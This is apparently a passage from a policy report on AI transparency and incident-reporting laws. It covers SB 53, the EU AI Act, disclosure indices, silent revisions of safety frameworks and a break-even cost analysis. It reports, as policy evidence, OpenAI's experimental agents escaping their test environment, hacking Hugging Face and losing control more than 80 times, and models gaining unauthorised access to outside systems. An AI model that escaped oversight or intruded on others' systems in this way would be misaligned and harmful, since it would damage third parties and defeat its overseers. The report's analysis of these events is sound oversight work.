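Stricter indicators probably account for part of this fall, but some companies also disclosed less than before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta had said how many chips it used for an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours, and it published no technical report. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to the index's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model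 Transparency Index* (2025).

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition. This shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but a frontier developer might lose more by doing so. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, a small fraction of what a frontier model costs, so its rivals have less to gain from its secrets. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most of it.

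The reasons companies give for withholding information also suggest that they worry disclosure would help competitors. Anthropic's entry lists the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that exact computing figures, combined with other details, could let competitors work out its methods.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average of those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. This fits the economic prediction that sellers disclose what their buyers will reward.

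### Results on security and risk

The 2025 edition also shows which safety information companies publish.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Measures against theft of model weights | 8 |
| Safeguards added to the model after initial training | 8 |
| Thresholds at which it considers a risk unacceptable | 7 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
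| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |

Three times as many companies publish capability results as risk results. Capability results help sell the model, but Wan and colleagues point out that risk results could help someone sue the company. Even the capability results are hard to interpret, because a model may have seen the test questions during training and no company adequately discloses how often this happened.

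Eight companies in the index described how they protect their model weights, a better result than earlier evidence would suggest. Wan and colleagues cite a study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. The index covers a different group of companies, and some of them disclosed their measures for the index itself. The eight include Google and Anthropic, which withhold other information on security grounds. Wan and colleagues believe that publishing this much detail reduces security little, if at all.

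### How developers revise their safety frameworks

An index records what a company has published at one moment, but the company can later change its commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven of the developers. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

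Developers published an account of eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes:

| How the developer's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified it | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the general subject, but not what changed or in which direction | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure, that 64% of changes were "silent", combines the last two rows. The 30% figure better supports a claim that developers said nothing at all. Neither figure includes xAI's four revisions, because xAI published no account of any of them.

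One partly hidden change was to Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the new text refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". An outsider would find it harder to tell when a model had crossed the new threshold. The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

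Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all 12 revisions, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the stricter standard, developers made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account identified a change or only its general subject. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the headline figure from 64% to 49%. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the study, although anyone can check the coding against the texts Zhu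 released.

SB 53 requires a large developer to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list what it changed. Zhu recommends requiring a list of every material change that states whether each one strengthens or weakens the framework. A marked-up copy would provide most of this information and take almost no effort to produce. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes.

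### New laws on training data

Laws on training data give an early indication of how developers respond when they must publish something new, although training data has little to do with weight security. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about data. In 2025, companies met an average of only 15% of the indicators about its size and contents.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers to publish a summary of the training content of each new general-purpose model, using an official six-page template. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. Many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared, but none of them had published a summary.

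Blankvoort and colleagues assessed the five summaries on 242 detailed points, covering whether the information was clear, complete, consistent, correct, easy to find and easy to understand. Providers had filled in some parts of the template adequately and struggled with others. The five summaries are weak evidence of how larger companies will comply, because the first providers to publish may be unusually willing to do so. The EU also could not impose fines until enforcement began in August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

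Companies responded faster to California's training-data law, AB 2013. Shen and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted statements within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. Some were vague. OpenAI's was short and general, and included the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, though it acknowledged that its training data might include copyrighted material and consumers' information. Few of the statements would let an author or a patient find out whether a company had used their data.

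### AI incidents and company filings

American securities law already requires listed companies to disclose their material risks, including those from AI. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how well those disclosures match the harm AI systems cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after the incident.

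One study sorted incidents and disclosures into 24 types of risk. In half of the 1,901 cases, the company had not disclosed the relevant type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing. In 44.5%, the company had disclosed the risk beforehand and continued to do so. Only 5.2% of incidents involved a type of risk that the company first disclosed afterwards. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

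Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company had already mentioned that type of harm in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but no filing before or after mentioned that type of risk.

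The share of incidents missed depends on how finely one sorts the risks, and falls from 50% to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as disclosure. AI models did most of the sorting, but their results closely matched those of a human who checked a sample. The databases contain only incidents that became public.

These filings are meant for investors, so it's unsurprising that they omit harms that cost the company nothing. Even a disclosure that covers the right subject can reveal little. Nearly half of the valid matches between an incident and an earlier disclosure relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite research on the securities regulator's 2011 guidance about cyber risk, which led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed to it. Their disclosures then became less useful for predicting which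 companies would suffer a breach.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and also grades the companies that build it. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Safety framework | Information sharing |
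|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | D | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D− |

The overall grade covers much more than disclosure, including safety research and military work. Even the information-sharing grade depends partly on a company's policy positions. One of its ten indicators is whether the company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, and another is its position on safety regulation. A developer that published everything could therefore still lose marks for opposing the institute's policies.

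Even so, the grades broadly agree with the transparency index, which comes from a group with different aims. Among the companies that both cover, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score highest on both, and Mistral and xAI score poorly on both. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. This is consistent with Zhu's finding that most changes to existing commitments weaken them.

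### Whether the laws changed what developers publish

The transparency index came too early to measure the effect of the EU's duties. Companies wrote their 2025 reports in May and June, before the duties began in August, and Wan and colleagues believe the rules had little effect on the scores. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that didn't, but without IBM the gap shrinks to about four points. Signing is also a poor indicator of which companies the Act covers, because it binds non-signatories too.

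Mistral, the only EU-based company in either index, signed the whole Code and still came last in the institute's grades the following summer. One company is weak evidence, but its result shows that a company can sign the Code and score very low. There is better evidence that the Code influenced what companies write about. Google added harmful manipulation, one of the Code's categories of systemic risk, to its safety framework.

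To study California's law, Zhu compared framework revisions from before and after 1 January 2026. Developers failed to identify 60% of material changes in three earlier revisions and 67% in five later ones. Only two developers appear in both sets of revisions, so the increase may mean nothing. The share of unidentified changes rose from 56% to 67% for Anthropic and fell from 75% to 48% for Google DeepMind.

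Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Four of those five were in the institute's index. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, one improved its overall grade, one declined and two stayed the same. Of the three Chinese companies, which have not published safety frameworks, two declined and one stayed the same. This is consistent with the law having slowed a general decline, but a difference of one or two grade steps among seven companies could easily have another cause. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use between the editions, which alone could have lowered some grades.

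SB 53 was never likely to cause a large increase in disclosure, because developers can meet its transparency-report duty with model cards or system cards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes publishing test results in these cards as common practice. The law may matter more by preventing companies from withdrawing information, as Meta and OpenAI did before it took effect. In that case, disclosure would stay the same if the law worked, and researchers could recognise the effect only by knowing what companies would otherwise have withdrawn.

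The European and Californian duties began five months apart and apply to many of the same companies, so their effects are hard to separate. Developers also knew the requirements in advance and could revise their documents before either start date, so comparing disclosures from before and after those dates is less informative. The models also became more dangerous over the same period. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that in the year after SB 53 passed, AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A company with such a model has more risks to report and more reason to reassure customers and officials, whatever the law requires, but it may also have more to hide from competitors.

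Researchers could reduce some of these problems by applying one fixed list of indicators to archived documents from before and after each law, for both covered and uncovered companies. They would still miss much of what the laws require, because the summaries of internal-use risks that California requires are confidential, as is most of what developers send to the EU's AI Office. A developer could therefore start telling regulators far more without raising its score on a public index.

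## How the reporting laws have worked in practice

No public evidence shows that a report filed under these laws has changed an official's decision, though most reports are confidential and officials may have acted on some quietly. California's SB 53 did badly in its first serious test, in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents broke into another company's systems. The state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Most of the disclosures that visibly changed decisions that year were made outside the reporting laws.

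### The Commerce Department's 2024 survey

The Commerce Department's January 2024 survey produced the first mandatory reports. Commerce does not appear to have published the answers, the number of companies that responded, or any decisions that followed. The secrecy rule in the Defense Production Act explains why the answers are not public, but it is a weaker reason for silence about the results. Officials could have announced, without naming companies, that they had warned two developers about weak security, for example.

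The scheme lasted less than a year, which left officials little time to act on the answers, so it is poor evidence that confidential reporting fails. But when President Trump revoked the order, nobody outside government could identify anything the survey had achieved.

### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of models that sabotage its work or escape its control. It also describes how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Much of this comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety policy Anthropic has had since 2023.

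Anthropic kept its compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. It said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, and the voluntary policy to set out what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. OpenAI similarly has a Frontier Governance Framework for compliance alongside its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework.

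SB 53 makes a developer follow the framework it publishes under the law. The developer can probably drop a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy without giving the public justification that the law requires for changes to the framework. Anthropic's promise to pause development unilaterally, which it abandoned in 2026, was in its voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents, so a developer can't claim in either one to have safeguards that it lacks.

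There is a decent argument for keeping a company's voluntary policy separate from its legally required framework. A company that could be fined for missing any target it sets will set easy ones, while a separate voluntary policy lets it set more ambitious ones. The drawback is that the law may not cover the promises outsiders most want to enforce. Anthropic also made its framework awkward to study by posting it on a portal that blocked ordinary copying and downloading.

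*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, lists choices California still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover and how to sort incoming incident reports. The wording of a framework had already led to a dispute in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group read the company's framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. The company said it was confident that it had complied.

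The state appears to have announced no action on the complaint. The dispute was over the meaning of an ambiguous passage that OpenAI had written itself. Critics of SB 53 predicted roughly this when they objected to letting companies choose their own commitments.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating unreleased research models. About 700 agents running on them compromised OpenAI's own systems and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). No human had told them to do this. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

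OpenAI has said that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Every incident-reporting law depends on developers noticing what their agents do, because deadlines run from discovery. Even a 24-hour deadline would not have started until Hugging Face contacted OpenAI.

Even then, OpenAI apparently had no duty to tell California. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody had been hurt, and the law counts a loss of control only if it causes injury. A lawyer could still argue that agents escaping a test environment fell under the law's separate clause on models that deceive their developers. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the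 state Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold.

Other laws also have gaps. In a September 2026 Reuters article, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella found that companies have no general duty under US law to disclose alarming behaviour they discover in testing. Each of the main rules can also fail to cover the July attack.

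| Rule | What triggers a report | Why it might miss the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury, or dangerous deception of the developer | Nobody was hurt, and the deception clause is open to argument |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market |
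| US securities rules | A cyber incident that a listed company judges material to investors | A loss to strangers may not matter to the developer's investors |
| State data-breach laws | Exposure of certain kinds of personal information | Agents can break into a system without exposing any |

The public found out anyway because OpenAI published an account, and the effects were large. OpenAI said it would build more isolated test environments, restrict internet access and tighten control over its model weights. In August, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after vetoing tougher rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

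Newsom's administration followed in November with proposals for state-set safety standards, continuing outside oversight, wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents as the reason. In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and would require companies to report incidents like the July attack. Disclosure gave legislators a reason to rewrite the rules, as supporters of "evidence-generating" laws hope it will, but the evidence did not come from the incident reports that SB 53 requires.

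Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. By that standard, the case for widening the incident definition is now fairly strong, because agents have demonstrated the risk. The extra reporting also looks manageable. OpenAI has told the Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each report took 20 hours to write, 80 reports would cost about $161,000 at the $100.61 hourly rate for lawyers used earlier. Sorting the reports would be harder for the state than writing them would be for OpenAI, because the state could easily miss a few serious escapes among dozens of trivial ones.

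The public doesn't know whether any developer filed a critical incident report in 2026, because the Office of Emergency Services keeps the reports confidential and its first summary isn't due until 2027. The statute, reproduced by CounselStack, lets the office share reports with legislators, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies, so a report could influence a decision before the summary is due. The office has also gained some expertise, since a contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works there.

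### What the Attorney General learned by subpoena

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight. No court has ruled on these claims.

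The suit is the most serious action California has taken against a frontier developer over safety, but the only statutes named on the complaint's first page are the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute. Even so, the suit weakens the argument that the state needed a new law to hold a developer to its public statements. SB 53 also requires developers to make such statements and sets a larger maximum fine for each violation.

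Bonta's office opened the OpenAI investigation only after the attack was public, and it had to use its general investigative powers. This fits ARI's complaint about the lack of systematic verification better than the view in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 empowers government to check companies' claims.

Those powers produced mixed results. The investigation established the figure of more than 80 losses of control, but the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state also alleges more broadly that the company obstructed the investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is true, it suggests that a legal duty to report every escape as it happens would have been more useful to the state than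 a demand for documents months later. Lawyers argue over what a company must hand over under a subpoena, and a clear reporting rule settles most of those arguments in advance.

### Europe since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have announced a fine in the first four months, but investigations into large companies normally take much longer than that, so it is too early to judge its enforcement. Enforcement is also hard to judge from outside because signatories to the Code of Practice send most of their reports to the AI Office in confidence.

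The July attack happened a few weeks before these powers began, but the question of whether developers must report incidents involving unreleased models will come up again. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models, so the company could argue that the Act never required a report. The Commission could answer that a provider must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. While the question remains open, Europe's broader incident definition may give it less early warning than it seems to, because developers keep their most capable models in-house for months before releasing them.

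### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most revealing check on what a developer says about itself came from a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports that assess, among other things, how much AI is speeding up its research. The speedup matters because a company whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities before it or anyone else is prepared for them.

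In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

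METR, the nonprofit evaluator, could read both versions. Using figures from the private one, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

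A ban on false statements would probably not have caught this. A figure of 1.97 is below 2, and Anthropic could say that it reported its best estimate in good faith. The public version left out the doubt about that estimate, which mattered a good deal to anyone who wanted to know whether the company was near a threshold. Only someone who could compare the two texts would have noticed the omission.

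Reading the private report was a small part of METR's work. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing, benchmark scores and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR compared the recent pace of improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

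| Measure | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's capability index, since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |

These ranges are wide. METR suggests that the last figure may be low because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.8-fold, so Anthropic's public statement could be literally correct even on METR's numbers. METR's criticism is better read as a finding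 about how a company summarises uncertain evidence than as proof that it got the number wrong.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026, when it found that the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). One problem was that the report relied on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions about how people used the model. A careful outside reader could have made some of these criticisms, but not the one METR made in November.

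### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and its terms allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

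Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing from it, although it could have vetoed publication altogether. The reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal Risk Report, so they had little confidential information to disclose. For its later report, METR had much deeper access and the right to publish, but it had to leave out most of its evidence. Some of this trade-off is probably unavoidable, because the data that best show how fast a company is moving also tend to show how it does so.

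Anthropic's reason is respectable. If the evidence helped rivals move faster, publishing it could worsen the risk METR was measuring, as the race models suggest. But the company also profits from keeping rivals behind, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction either reason would justify. METR could see the redacted material, which is some reassurance.

Ajeya Cotra had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that this kind of reassurance is not enough because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An accountant can publish only an opinion because the company's books are checked against known rules. Evaluators of loss-of-control risk have no such rules, and the field can't develop standards unless other researchers see the evidence. METR's own notice supports this argument more than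 it supports Anthropic. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain how to weigh it, so a second group of experts would be useful. Giving a second evaluator the full evidence under the same confidentiality terms would meet part of Cotra's objection without revealing the evidence to rivals.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Investors therefore learned of this before buying shares. The timing suggests METR's work had some influence, but Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, and it may already have been moving toward that decision.

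SB 53 played no visible part in this. The law requires Anthropic to send California confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. One of these summaries may have included the doubts that the public report left out, or it may have repeated the public wording, and no law would have required METR to check it.

### Embedded evaluators, staff and federal subpoenas

In October, Anthropic announced that METR would get employee-like access and explained why in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants them to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. In November,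 OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements allow closer scrutiny of a company than any law in force in the United States. But they last only as long as the developer is willing, since it chooses the evaluators and can let the agreement lapse. A developer with something serious to hide would be unlikely to sign one. California has begun to build a replacement that doesn't depend on goodwill. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

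Employees can also reveal what a company's reports omit. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law covers staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds poorly guarded weights while doing other work may not be protected. Protection also depends on whom they tell. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* lists the protected recipients as the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate.

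Outside evaluators are not on that list, and this gap already matters. OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One of the three confirmed being the company's contact with the evaluators METR and Redwood Research during reviews of the July attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less, and evaluators who hear only what the company has approved lose much of the benefit of inside access.

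By 30 September, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations after its models bypassed their security, disrupted their services or otherwise affected them, although no AI reporting law required it to. These notices are probably the clearest case of disclosure that let someone reduce harm, since each recipient could look for damage and fix the vulnerability. A rule requiring developers to notify the owners of systems their agents have entered would cost little and would reach the people with the strongest reason to act.

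The Federal Trade Commission can also demand documents. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for material on subjects including safety incidents and safeguards. It is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which could apply to a company that conceals a known weakness or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards, as Merken and Scarcella explain. The investigation has not yet produced a public finding. It also does not appear to be a cheap alternative to routine reporting, since Axios reported that Anthropic expected it might bring significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models.

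### Free-speech challenges

American courts could still strike down some reporting duties. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies have already used it to challenge California's disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that the state probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report to it how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state later agreed not to enforce these requirements. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court reached a similar conclusion about a law requiring online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful material.

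The companies in the second case would have given their assessments to the state, not published them, so confidentiality alone does not protect a reporting law. The content of the report matters more. Courts generally accept a duty to state plain facts, such as a model's release date or the date of its last security test. A duty to summarise catastrophic risk, much like the children's law, requires a judgement on a contested question. California could reply that SB 53 requires developers to report on the physical dangers of their own products, whereas both earlier laws required companies to take positions on what other people say.

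Elon Musk's company xAI began to test these arguments in December 2025, when it sued to block AB 2013, the law on training data. It argued that the law forced it to speak and destroyed the value of its trade secrets. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued, which leaves open whether a state can require such disclosures. The state would find it harder to defend SB 53's duty to assess catastrophic risk than a requirement to list datasets. If a court struck down that duty, the requirements to report narrower facts about security and incidents would have the best chance of surviving, and those facts are also the easiest for outsiders to check.

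## How large the public benefit must be to cover the cost

Nobody can put a dollar value on the harm that AI reporting laws prevent, but we can calculate how much they must prevent to cover their cost. Even at a high estimate of $50 million a year, reporting would pay for itself by averting one $100 billion disaster every 2,000 years. Nobody has shown that the existing laws prevent even this much harm.

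### Why nobody can price the benefit directly

Officials usually estimate the benefit of a safety rule by multiplying the number of accidents it prevents by the cost of each one. That works for seat belts because there are thousands of crashes to count. AI catastrophes are too rare for this method, and a transparency report prevents one only if somebody acts on it.

Suppose a developer notices half of the dangerous flaws in its models and accurately reports 60% of those it notices. Officials act on 20% of the accurate reports, and half of their actions work. Reporting would then stop 3% of dangerous flaws from causing harm (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5). Nobody has measured any of these rates for AI, and reporting would have no benefit if any one of them were zero.

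### The break-even calculation

Break-even analysis avoids this problem by calculating how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. For a rare disaster, the required cut in its annual probability equals the rule's annual cost divided by the harm the disaster would cause.

The calculation below uses two annual costs. The lower, $500,000, is roughly the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours at a lawyer's wage. The higher, $50 million, is about what a dozen developers would spend in total if each released three large models a year and testing and documenting each model cost what The Future Society estimates.

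| Annual cost, all developers | Required cut in the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm | Required cut in the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 5 percentage points | 0.05 points |
| $500,000 | 0.05 points | 0.0005 points |

The $1 billion figure is the property damage threshold in California's SB 53, which also sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. US agencies value preventing a death by what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, preventing one death among them is worth $13.7 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure in 2024 prices.

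Preventing fifty deaths is therefore worth $685 million. If reporting costs $50 million a year, it would have to cut the yearly chance of an event that kills fifty people by 7.3 percentage points to cover its cost, or by 3 points if the event also caused $1 billion in damage. Counting the deaths changes the required reduction much less than assuming $100 billion in damage instead of $1 billion.

Both cost figures exclude government spending, which for SB 53 is about $2.7 million a year. Including it raises the lower figure to $3.2 million and the required cut to 0.32 percentage points for a $1 billion harm and 0.0032 percentage points for a $100 billion harm.

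### Which assumption matters most

To pay for itself solely by preventing $1 billion disasters, a reporting scheme that costs $50 million a year would have to cut the yearly chance of one by five percentage points. If that chance is only 1%, no law can cut it by that much. A more useful measure is therefore the share of the risk that reporting would have to remove.

The more convincing studies of disclosure laws in other industries found that they reduced harm by roughly 5% to 15%. If AI reporting managed 5%, it would break even at these levels of risk:

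| Annual cost | Yearly chance of a $1 billion harm | Yearly chance of a $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| $3.2 million | 6.4% | 0.064% |
| $50 million | 100% | 1% |

Someone who thinks a $100 billion AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year should accept even the expensive version of the reporting requirements, while someone who puts the chance at 0.01% should accept only the cheapest. The answer depends mainly on the size and probability of the disaster, and people disagree about these far more than about the cost of writing reports.

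The 5% is also a guess, because the laws it is based on mostly dealt with common harms such as mining injuries and identity theft. If reporting achieves nothing, it isn't worth its cost, however large the risk.

The method is almost useless for very large harms. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a $50 million scheme covers its cost by cutting the yearly chance by only 0.0005 percentage points. No study could distinguish an effect that small from zero, so a useless rule would pass this test as easily as a good one. It also helps to ask whether anyone can explain how the report would lead someone to prevent the harm.

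The benefit of a reporting requirement includes only the harm that other measures would not have prevented. Suppose the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster would be 1% with no precautions, and that developers' own testing, outside evaluators and the fear of lawsuits lower it to 0.7%. If a reporting law lowers it further to 0.65%, the law's benefit is the last 0.05 percentage points, worth $50 million a year in expected harm avoided, rather than the full 0.35-point reduction.

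A law that requires only what companies already do is valuable only because a company might otherwise stop. If there is a 20% chance that a company would stop, and stopping would raise the risk by 0.05 percentage points, the law is worth about $10 million a year.

### How a federal agency used the method

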